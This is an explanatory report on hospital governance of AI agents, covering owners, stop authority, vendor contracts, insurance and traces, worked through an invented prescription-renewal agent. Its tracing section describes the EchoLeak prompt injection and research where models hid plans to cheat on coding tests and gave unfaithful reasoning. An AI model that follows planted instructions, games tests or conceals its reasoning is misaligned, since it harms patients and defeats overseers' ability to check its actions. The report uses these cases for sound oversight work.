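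Stopping an agent is a different job. If the invented renewal agent were writing ten wrong doses a day, a committee that meets monthly would presumably hold an emergency call rather than wait an average of 15 days for its next meeting, while the agent wrote 150 of them. But someone first has to decide that one pharmacist's odd report justifies the call, and then someone has to be willing to switch off a tool that renews 2,000 prescriptions a day. Each member can reasonably assume that a colleague will do it. Members also may not know the agent well, since CommonSpirit alone tracks 260 active AI tools.

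Duke Health gives each AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner. Joyce and colleagues report that both owners are accountable for the tool's deployment and join the review when staff flag a safety event involving it. They advise health systems generally to appoint one person who knows the clinical workflow and one who knows the tool. A vendor's product still needs a technical owner inside the hospital, and some health systems appoint a member of the IT staff. In the renewal example, the clinical owner can judge which patients a doubled dose endangers, and the technical owner knows which login to disable and whether the vendor installed anything the night before.

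Joyce and colleagues also recommend a separate governance team to oversee the people deploying the tool, with no shared members if possible. That seems sensible, since a department that has spent a year getting an agent to work is badly placed to judge whether it should launch.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers a sample table of responsibilities that a hospital should edit before using. The table makes the business owner accountable for monitoring a tool's performance, but it makes the chief information security officer accountable for detecting and classifying incidents, with the business owner only consulted. This division works for an incident like a stolen password. It works less well for the invented agent, whose login and traffic look normal, because a pharmacist or doctor is far more likely than the security officer to recognise the incident. The table makes both the chief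 information officer and the business owner accountable for rolling back a model, and it has no separate line for who decides to switch a tool off.

US guidance does not ask hospitals to name an owner for every agent. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in 2025. It calls for one or more designated people to lead the use of AI across the organisation, regular updates to the board, and policies that identify who monitors AI tools. The American Medical Association (AMA) puts executive accountability first among its steps for adopting AI. A hospital could do all this with one chief AI officer and still have nobody to call about a problem with the renewal agent outside working hours.

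In May 2026, CHAI expanded on the guidance with playbooks on eight subjects, including organisational structures and third-party management (CHAI, 2026). The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification soon afterwards. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, it covers a hospital's governance, safeguards, monitoring and training, but does not validate individual AI products. A certified hospital therefore still has to judge each agent itself.

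In England, DCB0160, the NHS standard for deploying health software, has for years required the deploying organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. This comes closer to naming an owner, because it puts a clinician in charge of the safety work on particular software. But one officer may cover many systems, and a hospital would still have to decide who can stop an agent overnight.

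There is little evidence on whether any of these arrangements prevents harm. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom works in Duke Health's AI governance programme, give no outcome figures for the paired owners. The main argument for naming an owner is how much harm an agent can do while people work out who is in charge.

### Nights, holidays and job changes

An owner who works office hours is away for most of the week. In the 62 hours from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday, the hypothetical renewal agent would write about 26 wrong doses if it worked at a steady rate. Each owner therefore needs a deputy, and the hospital has to write down who may stop the agent at any hour. It could allow either owner, either deputy, the on-call pharmacist or the overnight IT lead to stop the renewal agent without anyone else's approval.

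Several people can reasonably have this authority because a mistaken stop usually does little harm. If the pharmacist stops an agent that is working correctly at 10 p.m. and an owner restarts it at 8 a.m., about 830 renewals arrive late, and few patients will have needed their tablets overnight. If she waits for permission and the agent is faulty, patients may take the wrong dose. The argument is weaker for an agent whose work can't wait, such as one that passes dangerous blood-pressure readings to a nurse. Whoever stops that agent also has to start the fallback workflow, in which staff take over its work, or nobody will be watching the readings.

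Joyce and colleagues advise health systems to reassign accountability when people change roles or leave. This is easy to forget because the agent keeps working, even though the inventory still lists the previous owner and the vendor's next update notice goes to a closed mailbox. The Ontario breach began with a similar oversight, an invitation that nobody removed when a physician left.

A few routine arrangements would prevent most of this. Human resources can check every departing employee's name against the inventory. Vendors can send notices to a shared mailbox. The hospital can also make its approval of the agent lapse if the owner's post stays empty for, say, five working days. That last rule is harsh on a department that depends on the agent, but it gives the department a strong reason to find a successor.

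### Permitted and forbidden actions

UCHealth in Colorado does not let its agents place orders. They work on documentation, patient flow, billing and scheduling, with strict permissions and full audit logs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026). AI can recommend a treatment and prepare the order, but a clinician has to click "accept". Richard Zane, UCHealth's chief medical and innovation officer, attributes the limit to regulation, liability and culture rather than the models' current abilities.

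An agent without ordering access can't issue a wrong dose by itself, but it can prepare one that a clinician accepts without looking closely. In the invented example, one in every 200 of the agent's 2,000 daily renewals has an altered dose. A clinician who had to approve them all might well miss an altered dose after 199 correct ones. Joyce and colleagues warn about this tendency to over-rely on automated output, known as automation bias.

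The list of permitted actions should be complete, so that anything missing from it is forbidden. A separate list of forbidden actions is still useful for actions that are easily confused with permitted ones. For example, if an agent may renew a prescription but not change it, the second list should include changing prescriptions, and staff can test this limit before launch by asking the agent to change one.

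A short list of permitted tasks also makes deviations easier to recognise. WellSpan Health, a nine-hospital system, has an agent called ANNA that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month, but AHA reports that it works only on outreach to close gaps in care and on safety monitoring. If ANNA rescheduled a surgery, staff could easily tell that it had gone outside its limits.

The hospital needs to know what enforces each limit. Some limits exist only in the agent's written instructions and hold only as long as the model follows them. The EHR can enforce others through the agent's login permissions, whatever the model does. The rule "Never change a dose" would be much safer if the renewal function copied the dose from the previous prescription and gave the agent no field to type in, which would make the ten wrong doses a day impossible.

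Login permissions can't enforce every limit. For example, they can't make an agent notice that a patient sounds confused. Permissions can also change without anyone at the hospital changing them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that vendors may reset security settings to their defaults during an update, so the technical owner has to check the permissions again after each one.

### Hand-over rules

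A hand-over rule needs a trigger, a recipient, a time limit and a next step if nobody answers. Utah's rule on conflicting newer prescriptions has a trigger that anyone can check from the records. A general rule to hand over anything doubtful lacks such a trigger but is still worth having as a backup.

Hand-overs also need staff. In the Utah pilot, the AI passed 28% of requests to a physician. If the invented agent did the same, it would hand over about 780 requests a day on top of its 2,000 renewals (2,000 ÷ 0.72 × 0.28). At three minutes each, they would take 39 hours of clinicians' time a day, or the work of about five people. A hospital that hasn't budgeted for this will build up a queue, and some patients will run out of tablets while they wait.

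Staff will then want to loosen the rules, with some justification, since the Utah physicians judged 31% of the hand-overs overcautious. Loosening a rule changes the agent's configured behaviour, so the clinical owner has to approve it and record the date. Otherwise, investigators won't know which rule applied on the day of an incident.

### Approving the launch

Health systems differ on who should approve an agent. Emory lets departments and clinical specialties develop their own governance, but escalates a proposal for further oversight if it involves autonomy in dealing with patients, agentic behaviour, conflicts of interest or unauthorised use of AI. Its chief AI officer, Nabile Safdar, told Becker's Hospital Review that a single committee can become a choke point. AHA reports that Intermountain has written responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee and aims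 to go from idea to decision within 30 days.

Bryan Health sends every proposal to one working group first. Five groups, covering clinical care, IT and security, law and compliance, quality, and data analytics, may then apply their 12-question assessments. The working group combines their findings into one risk profile for the team that will install the tool. Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* describes the process at Valley Health System in New Jersey, where vendors fill in a questionnaire about design, bias, retraining and hallucinations, and a task force makes recommendations, but clinicians keep the authority to decide.

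The hypothetical renewal agent would set off at least two of Emory's triggers, and Bryan's groups would have many chances to ask about doses. Either process could still miss a fault introduced by an update months later. Joyce and colleagues note that Bryan was still defining its criteria for post-launch oversight.

Many hospitals review riskier tools more thoroughly. Parkview Health in Indiana sorts tools into high, medium and low risk, and gives scheduling assistants a lighter review. This saves effort, but tools in the same category can carry different risks. For example, software that books committee meetings and an agent that can cancel a chemotherapy visit are both scheduling tools. A safer approach is to base the level of review on the most harmful action the agent's permissions allow.

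Whoever approves the launch should withhold approval until the response plan is ready. Joyce and colleagues want plans for pausing the tool and a substitute workflow in place before deployment. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to rehearse AI incidents before launch and to record a formal sign-off. The rehearsal for the renewal agent could be short. In it, a community pharmacist reports a doubled dose on a Saturday evening, and the on-call pharmacist has to find out who is responsible, stop the agent and leave the clinics able to renew prescriptions by hand on Monday. The launch should wait if the on-call pharmacist can't do all three.

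Hospitals can also start an agent in shadow mode, in which it handles real cases while the hospital records its outputs without carrying them out. Zane told Becker's Hospital Review that UCHealth's agents can start in a "shadow-like mode" and gain autonomy once they prove accurate. Yale New Haven Health has a similar policy for administrative work, requiring extensive human checking until a model exceeds set thresholds and periodic audits after that.

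The right length for a shadow run depends on how rare a fault the hospital wants to find. If an agent alters 0.5% of doses, 600 renewals give a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered dose (1 − 0.995^600). The invented agent would process that many in about seven hours. For the same chance of finding a fault that affects one renewal in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 renewals, or 15 days. Both figures assume that every output is checked against the right answer. A simple program can check a dose, but a person has to listen to a phone conversation. WellSpan says that people review every interaction before ANNA gets more autonomy. At two minutes a call, reviewing ANNA's present volume would take about 4,700 hours a month, or roughly 30 full-time staff, so the full review may apply only to an early stage.

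The hypothetical agent would have passed a shadow run before launch, because it changed no doses until the vendor updated it. An agent shouldn't automatically keep its autonomy after a version change. Another day in shadow mode after the update would almost certainly have exposed the fault before it reached a patient.

### The vendor contract

The sample contract clauses from the Health Sector Coordinating Council require the vendor to send detailed release notes at least 30 days before an update and to install it in a test environment first. The hospital may delay or reject the update, and the vendor must help it return to the previous version if performance gets worse. For security patches, the Council suggests 72 hours' notice.

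The vendor may not control when the model changes, because many agents run on another company's model. The council recommends that contracts require vendors to disclose these models and report changes to them. For an agent that writes prescriptions, a hospital could also require that the model version stay fixed between tested updates.

The sample wording gives the vendor 2 hours to report a critical incident and 24 hours to report any other. The vendor must also supply system logs and forensic support, help contain the incident at no extra charge, and investigate the root cause. A separate clause provides for technical support at all hours, with a suggested response time of one hour for critical issues.

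These terms are good, but they leave gaps. The clause on incidents doesn't specify when the two hours begin or who decides that an event is critical. A vendor could decide that ten wrong doses in 2,000 renewals aren't critical because 99.5% of the renewals were correct. "System logs" may also leave out much of the trace, the linked record of what the agent read and did, so the contract should specify what the logs must contain and how long the vendor keeps them. One sample clause requires the vendor's written approval after a pilot before the hospital can fully use the product. A hospital that copies this clause should require its own approval too.

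Small providers may not be able to change any of this. CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, lists limited negotiating power in vendor contracts, stretched compliance teams and staff turnover among its members' difficulties. A small clinic should start with the controls it can set up without the vendor's help, above all the ability to disable the agent's login. It should then ask the vendor for notice of updates. If the vendor refuses, the clinic has a good reason not to let that agent write prescriptions.

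### Insurance exclusions for AI

A hospital also needs to know who would pay for harm caused by an AI agent. Hashimoto and colleagues note that institutions may be liable for negligent implementation or oversight of AI, and insurers have begun to exclude AI from policies that used to cover it by default.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, published three exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies. Under the broadest, CG 40 47, the insurer doesn't pay when generative AI hurts someone, damages property or causes "personal and advertising injury". CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to coverage for products and completed work. Many leading insurers have filed to adopt the exclusions, according to the National Law Review.

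These forms would make little difference to a patient's claim over a wrong dose, because general liability policies already exclude professional services. A hospital would claim under its professional liability policy instead, and some insurers have written AI exclusions for those policies too. Hamilton Select has an endorsement excluding claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion that applies to the use of any AI by anyone.

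Even without an exclusion, insurance coverage can be less clear for agents than it usually is for AI scribes. If a physician reads an AI-written note and misses an error, the claim is ordinary malpractice. If the error goes straight into a prescription with no person involved, it is less clear that the professional liability policy applies, according to the National Law Review. That uncertainty would apply to a renewal agent that works without review.

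The vendor's insurance is another possible source of money. The National Law Review presumes that a policy sold to an AI vendor wouldn't exclude AI. But it also reports that Philadelphia Insurance has drafted an exclusion in its technology policy for content the insured creates for others with generative AI, so the hospital should ask to see the vendor's policy. The contract may also cap what the vendor owes.

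Courts interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer, so some of the broadest ones may fail. A hospital would find out only through a dispute, which costs much more than getting a written answer from the insurer before launch. The inventory also helps the hospital describe its use of AI accurately in the application, because an insurer could try to rescind the policy over an inaccurate description.

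### A completed page for the renewal agent

The agent, people and terms in this table are invented. The last column shows what would make each entry hold in practice.

| Item | Entry | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Prescription-renewal agent, release 4.2, with its own EHR login | Technical owner updates the entry at each release |
| Clinical owner | Dr Hallam, family medicine; deputy Dr Ortiz | Human resources checks leavers against the inventory |
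| Technical owner | J. Brandt, EHR team; deputy K. Soto | Same check |
| May stop it, acting alone | Both owners, both deputies, on-call pharmacist, overnight IT lead | Each has access to the stop control and has practised using it |
| May restart it | Clinical owner, with the technical owner's written agreement | EHR team restores the login only on both signatures |
| May read | Medicines, allergies, recent lab results | EHR login |
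| May do | Renew a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose and schedule | EHR login allows renewals |
| May never do | Start a medicine or renew a controlled drug | EHR login blocks both |
| May never do | Change a dose | Agent's instructions only |
| Must hand over | Conflicting newer prescription, missing lab result, reported side effect, anything else doubtful | Agent's instructions; clinical owner reads a weekly sample |
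| Hand-overs go to | The patient's clinic, for an answer within one working day; after that, the duty physician | Timer on the EHR queue |
| While it is off | Clinic staff renew by hand, starting with patients who have the fewest tablets left | Rehearsal before launch and once a year |
| Vendor | 30 days' notice of updates, access to traces, emergency number | Contract; technical owner has tested the number at night |
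| Approval | Release 4.2 only; lapses if an owner's post is empty for five working days | Governance team reviews the inventory monthly |

The weakest entry is the one on doses. In this EHR, any login that can renew a prescription can also edit the dose, so the most important limit depends entirely on the model following its instructions. Before launch, the hospital can ask the EHR vendor for a narrower permission, arrange a separate check of every dose, or keep the agent from sending renewals until one of these is in place. The entry on approval is also weak, because if the vendor installs release 4.3 without telling anyone, the agent will be running without approval and the page will still look correct.

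### Signs that ownership exists only on paper

A hospital can fill in every line of such a page and still have no working owner. Some signs are easy to check:

- The owner's name is a department, a committee or the vendor.
- The named person learns that they own the agent when someone calls to ask about it.
- One executive owns forty agents and can't describe what any of them is forbidden to do.
- The owner has authority to stop the agent but has to file an IT ticket to do it.
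- The owner and the deputy are away in the same week, and nobody has noticed.
- The vendor has released several updates since launch, but the inventory still shows the first version.
- The clinical owner has never read a sample of the agent's hand-overs.
- Staff who stop an agent by mistake get a reprimand, so the on-call pharmacist calls around for permission first.

The last of these can make an otherwise good plan fail, and it won't show up in any document. The governance team can look for it by asking a few night staff what they think would happen to them if they stopped the agent and were wrong.

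## Recording what the agent did

After someone stops an agent, its owners have to establish what it did, to which patients and why. They would probably start with the EHR's audit log, which records who opened or changed each chart. For one wrong dose by the invented renewal agent, the log might contain a single line: 09:14, account RENEWAL-AGENT, patient 4471, lisinopril order changed. (Lisinopril is a blood-pressure drug.)

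That line is accurate, but it leaves out what the patient requested, which parts of the chart the agent read, which release was running and whether a clinician approved the change. Hospitals use audit logs largely to catch people who open charts without a good reason. Researchers have also used them to study clinicians' work, but the logs don't capture the use of AI models, according to *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025). To record the missing details, a hospital needs a full trace.

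### A separate identity for each agent

A trace is much less useful if the agent works under a doctor's login. The audit log would list the agent's 2,000 renewals a day under that doctor's name, and nobody could tell them from the doctor's own prescriptions. Disabling the login to stop the agent would also lock the doctor out. Two agents from the same vendor need separate logins for the same reasons.

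A prescription has to name a prescriber even if software wrote it, so the record needs one field for the account that acted and another for the clinician whose authority covered the prescription.

Many health systems don't keep AI agents' logins separate from those of human users. TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* reports on a survey for Semperis, which sells identity-security software. About 66% of healthcare respondents said their organisations register, authenticate and authorise AI identities, and nearly half said they do this separately from human identities. The respondents were IT and security professionals, who can answer only for the agents they know about.

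### The fields and the questions they answer

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as "renew this prescription". In a hospital, these calls usually pass through an integration layer, the software that carries messages between the EHR and other systems. The table lists the fields a usable trace needs.

| Field | Question it answers | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
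| Agent identity | Which agent acted, and under which login? | EHR and agent platform |
| Trigger | Which person or event started the task, and what was the exact request? | Patient portal, phone system or scheduler |
| Version | Which agent release, AI model and settings were running? | Agent platform |
| Inputs | What did the agent read, as it stood at that moment? | Integration layer |
| Tool calls and results | What did the agent try to do, and what came back? | Integration layer |
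| Hand-overs | Did the agent pass the task to a person, and did anyone answer? | Agent platform and EHR queue |
| Human approvals | Who accepted, changed or rejected the action, and what was on their screen? | EHR |
| Before and after | What did the record contain before the action and after it? | EHR |

The version field needs more than one entry, because the vendor can change the agent's code, the hospital can change a setting, and another company can change the underlying model. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents a research tool for auditing agents. The tool logs both the model name that the researcher requested and the one that the provider reported, since the same name may not always refer to the same model. Hospitals should log both names too. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that the links between software updates and adverse events are incomplete for AI devices already on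 the market.

Noori and colleagues logged BEACON, an AI tool that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Its predicted risk fell as the age of a patient's latest laboratory results rose from under 2 hours to over 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Recording the inputs revealed this pattern, which staff at the bedside could not have seen. A log of the risk scores alone would have shown low numbers with no explanation.

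A trace also has to cover cases where the agent does nothing. MedLog, the logging protocol that Noori and colleagues propose, writes its first entry when the model starts work, so a record exists even if the model then fails. If a home-monitoring agent receives a dangerous reading and alerts nobody, the trace would contain a trigger without a hand-over, which a program can search for.

Approvals are easy to record badly. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Eren Akgün and Akgün, 2026) uses the term "epistemic placebo" for oversight that looks like compliance but lacks an essential part, such as a competent reviewer or an auditable record of reviewers' decisions. For clinics with few resources, the paper accepts a minimal log that marks each output as reviewed or not reviewed. That is better than nothing, but a clinician who accepts 200 renewals in ten minutes would produce 200 entries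 marked "reviewed". Recording the time spent on each renewal, an average of three seconds, would be more informative.

### Joining the parts

The fields come from at least three systems, which often have two or more owners between them. The simplest way to join the fields is to create one task identifier when the request arrives and have every system copy it into its own log. If the patient's request opens task T-90817, the agent platform, the integration layer and the EHR should all include T-90817 in every related log entry. MedLog has one identifier for the whole run and another that links each step to the one before it, which helps when one agent passes work to another.

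Software engineers already use distributed tracing to follow a single request through many services. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) compares agent tracing to this practice but points out that an agent's trace has to reconstruct a path of decisions, including the prompts and retrieved text that led to an action.

If an EHR has nowhere to store an outside identifier, the hospital can match entries by login, patient and time. This usually works, but it gets harder when a patient renews several medicines at once or the agent repeats a failed call.

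Matching logs by time also requires the clocks to agree, and small errors can mislead investigators. Suppose the agent reads a prescription at 09:14:05 and changes the dose at 09:14:10, but the EHR's clock is ten seconds slow and stamps the change 09:14:00. Anyone who combines the two logs will conclude that somebody else changed the dose before the agent read it, and will look for that person. All the systems should take their time from the same source and log it in the same time zone.

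Someone also has to be responsible for the joined record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that when agents from different organisations work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the audit trail coherent. In a hospital, that may be the vendor. Eren Akgün and Akgün make the healthcare institution accountable for the audit trail and have outside auditors check it. The two positions are compatible if the contract requires the vendor to deliver joined records and the hospital tests that it does.

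The record also has to be hard to alter. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance framework for clinical agents, puts each decision record in a tamper-evident ledger. In a common design for such ledgers, every entry contains a short code computed from the previous entry, so if anyone edits an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. The agent should at most be able to add entries to the log, never edit them. The tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* goes further and hides the logging software from the agent.

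### Current standards

No single standard covers the whole trace. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common names for data on the agent's side of the trace, including the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the data source, the model requested and the model that responded. A companion document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers individual calls to a model.

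A vendor can follow these conventions and still deliver a trace that lacks the detail a hospital needs. The conventions require the agent's version only when it is available, and they only recommend recording the name of the model that responded. The system's instructions and the messages sent to the model are opt-in, so by default the trace leaves out much of what someone asked the agent and what the agent read. That default is sensible for privacy, but a hospital has to decide deliberately whether to keep it.

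The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the AI parts in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One change renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search for the old name would miss later records. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, advises adopting the conventions and tracking their versions.

On the EHR side, the main standard is Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), which defines how health software exchanges records. Its AuditEvent resource records who did what, when, to which record and whether it succeeded. FHIR uses "agent" for any participant, including a nurse. One AuditEvent can list several participants, so it can identify both the software that acted and the clinician responsible. FHIR's related Provenance resource describes how a particular version of a chart entry was produced.

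Noori and colleagues designed MedLog to work with both OpenTelemetry, which can carry the entries, and FHIR, which can tie them to the patient and the clinician. They tested it in four deployments in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States, which together produced over 3.1 million records. This is good evidence that hospitals can log AI at scale. But the tools they logged predicted deterioration, tracked tetanus, extracted data for quality reports and predicted missed appointments. None of them wrote prescriptions, so there is still little evidence of how well the protocol works with agents that act on their own.

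### What investigators need

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start with the possible causes of an incident and identify the information needed to confirm or rule out each one. They divide causes into system factors, such as training or a faulty update; contextual factors, such as an unclear task or hostile text on a web page; and cognitive errors, which are observable failures in noticing, interpreting, deciding or acting. They state that the term "cognitive errors" doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

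Their list has three parts:

- Activity logs: all inputs and outputs of the model and of the code around it, including prompts, retrieved text, reasoning and actions, with times and identifiers.
- System documentation and access: the exact version, a log of what changed in each version, the settings, and in severe cases enough access to run the same version again.
- Tool information: which tools the agent had and in which version, how it got access, what errors occurred, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

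A hospital's own logs can supply much of the first and third parts. The second depends largely on the vendor.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant disclose confidential data. Researchers reported it, and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public accounts, which lacked this information, whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The first explanation would call for a clearer separation between email text and instructions, and the second for a model that refuses more reliably. Someone with the full logs could probably have narrowed down the cause.

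This list is based on reasoning, and nobody appears to have tested whether having everything on it helps investigators find more causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent. Hospitals should start with this list and revise it after their first few investigations.

### One wrong renewal, step by step

This trace is invented. It covers one of the renewal agent's ten wrong doses on a Tuesday, a week after the vendor's update. The hospital has approved only release 4.2.

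| Time | Source | Entry for task T-90817 |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Patient portal | Patient 4471 requests a renewal of lisinopril |
| 09:14:03 | Agent platform | Renewal agent, release 4.3; hospital settings unchanged since launch |
| 09:14:05 | Integration layer | Agent requests the medicine list; EHR returns lisinopril 10 mg (active) and lisinopril 20 mg (stopped in February) |
| 09:14:06 | Integration layer | Agent requests recent lab results; EHR returns normal kidney function and potassium |
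| 09:14:08 | Agent platform | Model's written reasoning: "Labs normal. Dose unchanged. Renew." |
| 09:14:08 | Agent platform | No hand-over; no human approval required |
| 09:14:10 | Integration layer | Agent calls "renew prescription" with a dose of 20 mg; EHR accepts |
| 09:14:10 | EHR | Before: 10 mg once a day. After: 20 mg once a day |

The trace rules out several explanations. The patient didn't ask for a higher dose, and no doctor had ordered one, because the active prescription was for 10 mg when the agent read it. The inputs contained no hostile instructions, and the EHR stored exactly what it received. The dose changed between the reading at 09:14:05 and the call at 09:14:10, so the fault was inside the agent. The trace also shows another deviation, which is that release 4.3 was running without approval.

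The entries also suggest a cause. The agent's 20 mg matches a prescription that a doctor stopped in February, so the agent may have copied the dose from the wrong line. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the new release would be a system factor, and the list that mixes active and stopped medicines would be a contextual factor. One trace can't prove this, but the explanation becomes much stronger if the other wrong doses also match stopped prescriptions. The hospital would then know which patients to look for first.

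The version field also allows a comparison between releases. Suppose release 4.2 handled 480,000 renewals over eight months and changed no doses, while release 4.3 has handled 14,000 in a week and changed 70. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Something other than the release could have changed on the same day, but the trace shows that the hospital's settings didn't.

Giving the agent the same request again may not reproduce what it did. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent can take different paths from the same starting point, because models work partly at random and the tools around them vary. A correct dose on the second run therefore wouldn't rule out an error by the agent in the first. In this case, the starting point has also changed. The chart now lists 20 mg as the active dose, so an agent that worked perfectly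 would renew it at 20 mg. That renewal would look unchanged to anyone who compared it only with the previous one.

### The same trace without the version

If the entry at 09:14:03 contains only "renewal agent", the rest of the trace still shows that the agent wrote the wrong dose, and probably where the number came from. The owners can still stop the agent and call the patient.

The owners can no longer show that release 4.3 was responsible. The vendor's release date is a poor substitute, because vendors often move customers to a new version gradually. If release 4.3 handled a tenth of the renewals on the first day and all of them by the seventh, the share of wrong doses would climb slowly through the week. That would look like a gradual change in the patients or the data, and the owners might spend days investigating the wrong cause.

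The hospital's staff also don't know whether going back to release 4.2 would help, since that release may have caused some of the wrong doses. They can't prove that the vendor installed an update without notice, and the vendor can reasonably ask whether the hospital changed a setting.

Without a record of the agent's version, the hospital also has to search more renewals for affected patients. It can't safely limit the search to the 14,000 renewals made by release 4.3, so it has to include the 480,000 earlier ones. This matters little for changed doses, because a program can compare all the prescriptions in the EHR, but it matters a great deal for faults that a person has to judge, such as bad advice in a message to a patient. At two minutes each, reading 14,000 messages takes about 470 hours, and reading 494,000 takes about 16,500.

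### Why the model's written reasoning is weaker evidence

At 09:14:08 the model wrote "Dose unchanged" in its reasoning, but two seconds later the agent sent a changed dose. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the change and closed the case.

A tool call is a record of something that happened, and the EHR holds an independent copy of the result. The model also writes out its reasoning, but that text may not describe the process that produced the action. In a 2023 experiment cited by Ezell and colleagues, Turpin and co-workers gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. Newer models may do better.

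Training can also make an agent's written reasoning less informative. Ezell and colleagues describe OpenAI research in which an agent openly wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat on a coding test by skipping it. When the researchers penalised such reasoning during training, models could learn to hide the plan and still cheat. A hospital generally can't tell whether a vendor's model was trained this way.

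The record may not include the agent's reasoning. Model providers may release only a summary of it or nothing, and *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents from their traces, includes it only "when available".

The agent's recorded explanation is still worth keeping because investigators can use it to form hypotheses. "Dose unchanged" fits better with the agent mistaking the stopped prescription for the current one than with it deliberately raising the dose because of high blood pressure. But to test that idea, investigators need the recorded inputs and doses for the other 69 patients. The same caution applies to any explanation the model generates afterwards.

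### How long to keep traces

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. For AI in medical devices, the Act's requirements apply from August 2028, according to Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. An agent that only books appointments would probably not count as high-risk. A hospital's duty may not cover logs on a vendor's servers, because the hospital may have no control over them, but the Act puts a similar duty on the vendor for the logs it controls.

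Six months is too short a time to keep traces from an agent that renews prescriptions. If a wrong dose in January is first noticed in a blood test at a yearly check-up in December, the hospital could lawfully have deleted the trace by then. Legal claims can arise even later. Santangelo and colleagues note that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and claims under it can generally arise for up to ten years.

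US law doesn't clearly specify how long hospitals must keep traces. The security rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. They must keep policies and other required documentation for six years, but the rule doesn't set a period for the logs themselves. Medicare requires hospitals to keep medical records for at least five years, and states have their own rules, often with longer periods for children. The hospital's lawyers should decide before launch whether a trace is part of the medical record.

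Noori and colleagues suggest keeping short summaries for a long time and detailed records for a shorter time. They also suggest tracing everything after a major update, but tracing only a sample or only risky cases in normal operation. Sampling saves space but records few examples of rare faults. With a 5% sample, the invented agent's ten wrong doses a day would leave about one detailed trace every two days. Full tracing also won't start after an update if the vendor doesn't announce it.

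Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle to keeping text traces. If each task takes 200 kilobytes, the renewal agent's full traces would take up about 150 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. A reasonable policy would be to keep every full trace for two years, and a short record of the login, version, action and result for as long as the prescription is kept.

The model provider often keeps records for a shorter time than the hospital or the vendor. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Some customers can arrange for providers to keep nothing, which protects patients' privacy but leaves investigators without those records unless the hospital or the vendor has its own copy. The response plan should therefore include an order to suspend deletion, which the hospital sends to the vendor and the model provider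 on the day someone first suspects an incident.

### Who may read them, and what they expose

A full trace contains a copy of everything the agent read. Over a year of renewals, these copies add up to a second set of medicine lists and lab results, possibly with weaker protection than the EHR. The logs also show how quickly each clinician approved each action.

One remedy, which Noori and colleagues recommend, is to store a pointer to the chart entry instead of its content. The pointer has to lead to the entry as it stood at the time. A pointer to "current lisinopril order" would now lead to 20 mg, and the sample trace would lose its most important evidence. FHIR systems can number each version of an entry, so a pointer can identify the right one if the EHR keeps old versions.

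Access can follow the same division. The owners and the safety team could see the short records at any time, since they need them for routine checks and live alerts. Anyone opening the patient content would have to give a reason, and the system would log who opened it. The vendor would get only the traces it needs for the investigation, with names removed where possible. A hospital should also tell clinicians whether managers may use approval times to assess them, because clinicians who expect this may leave the screen open longer.

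*AI Governance in Health Information Practice* (Stokes and Houser, 2026) warns that some vendors keep patient data to improve their products, and that AI platforms may operate outside a hospital's established audit controls. It recommends contracts that forbid vendors from training on the data without the hospital's permission.

### What a vendor may not share

Vendors may refuse to hand over their instructions to the model, the code around it, details of its training or its raw reasoning. They have commercial reasons, and also a security reason, because detailed records can help outsiders copy or attack a model. Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators examine sensitive material on the vendor's premises or through restricted access, but acknowledge that this cooperation is voluntary without regulation.

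Santangelo and colleagues want contracts to settle access to logs in advance. A hospital with little bargaining power can still record much of what the agent does, because everything the agent reads or changes has to pass through the hospital's integration layer or EHR. The hospital can log the inputs, the tool calls, and the chart before and after each change there, whatever the vendor decides. Noori and colleagues note that a hospital can add such logging at the connection points without modifying the AI model.

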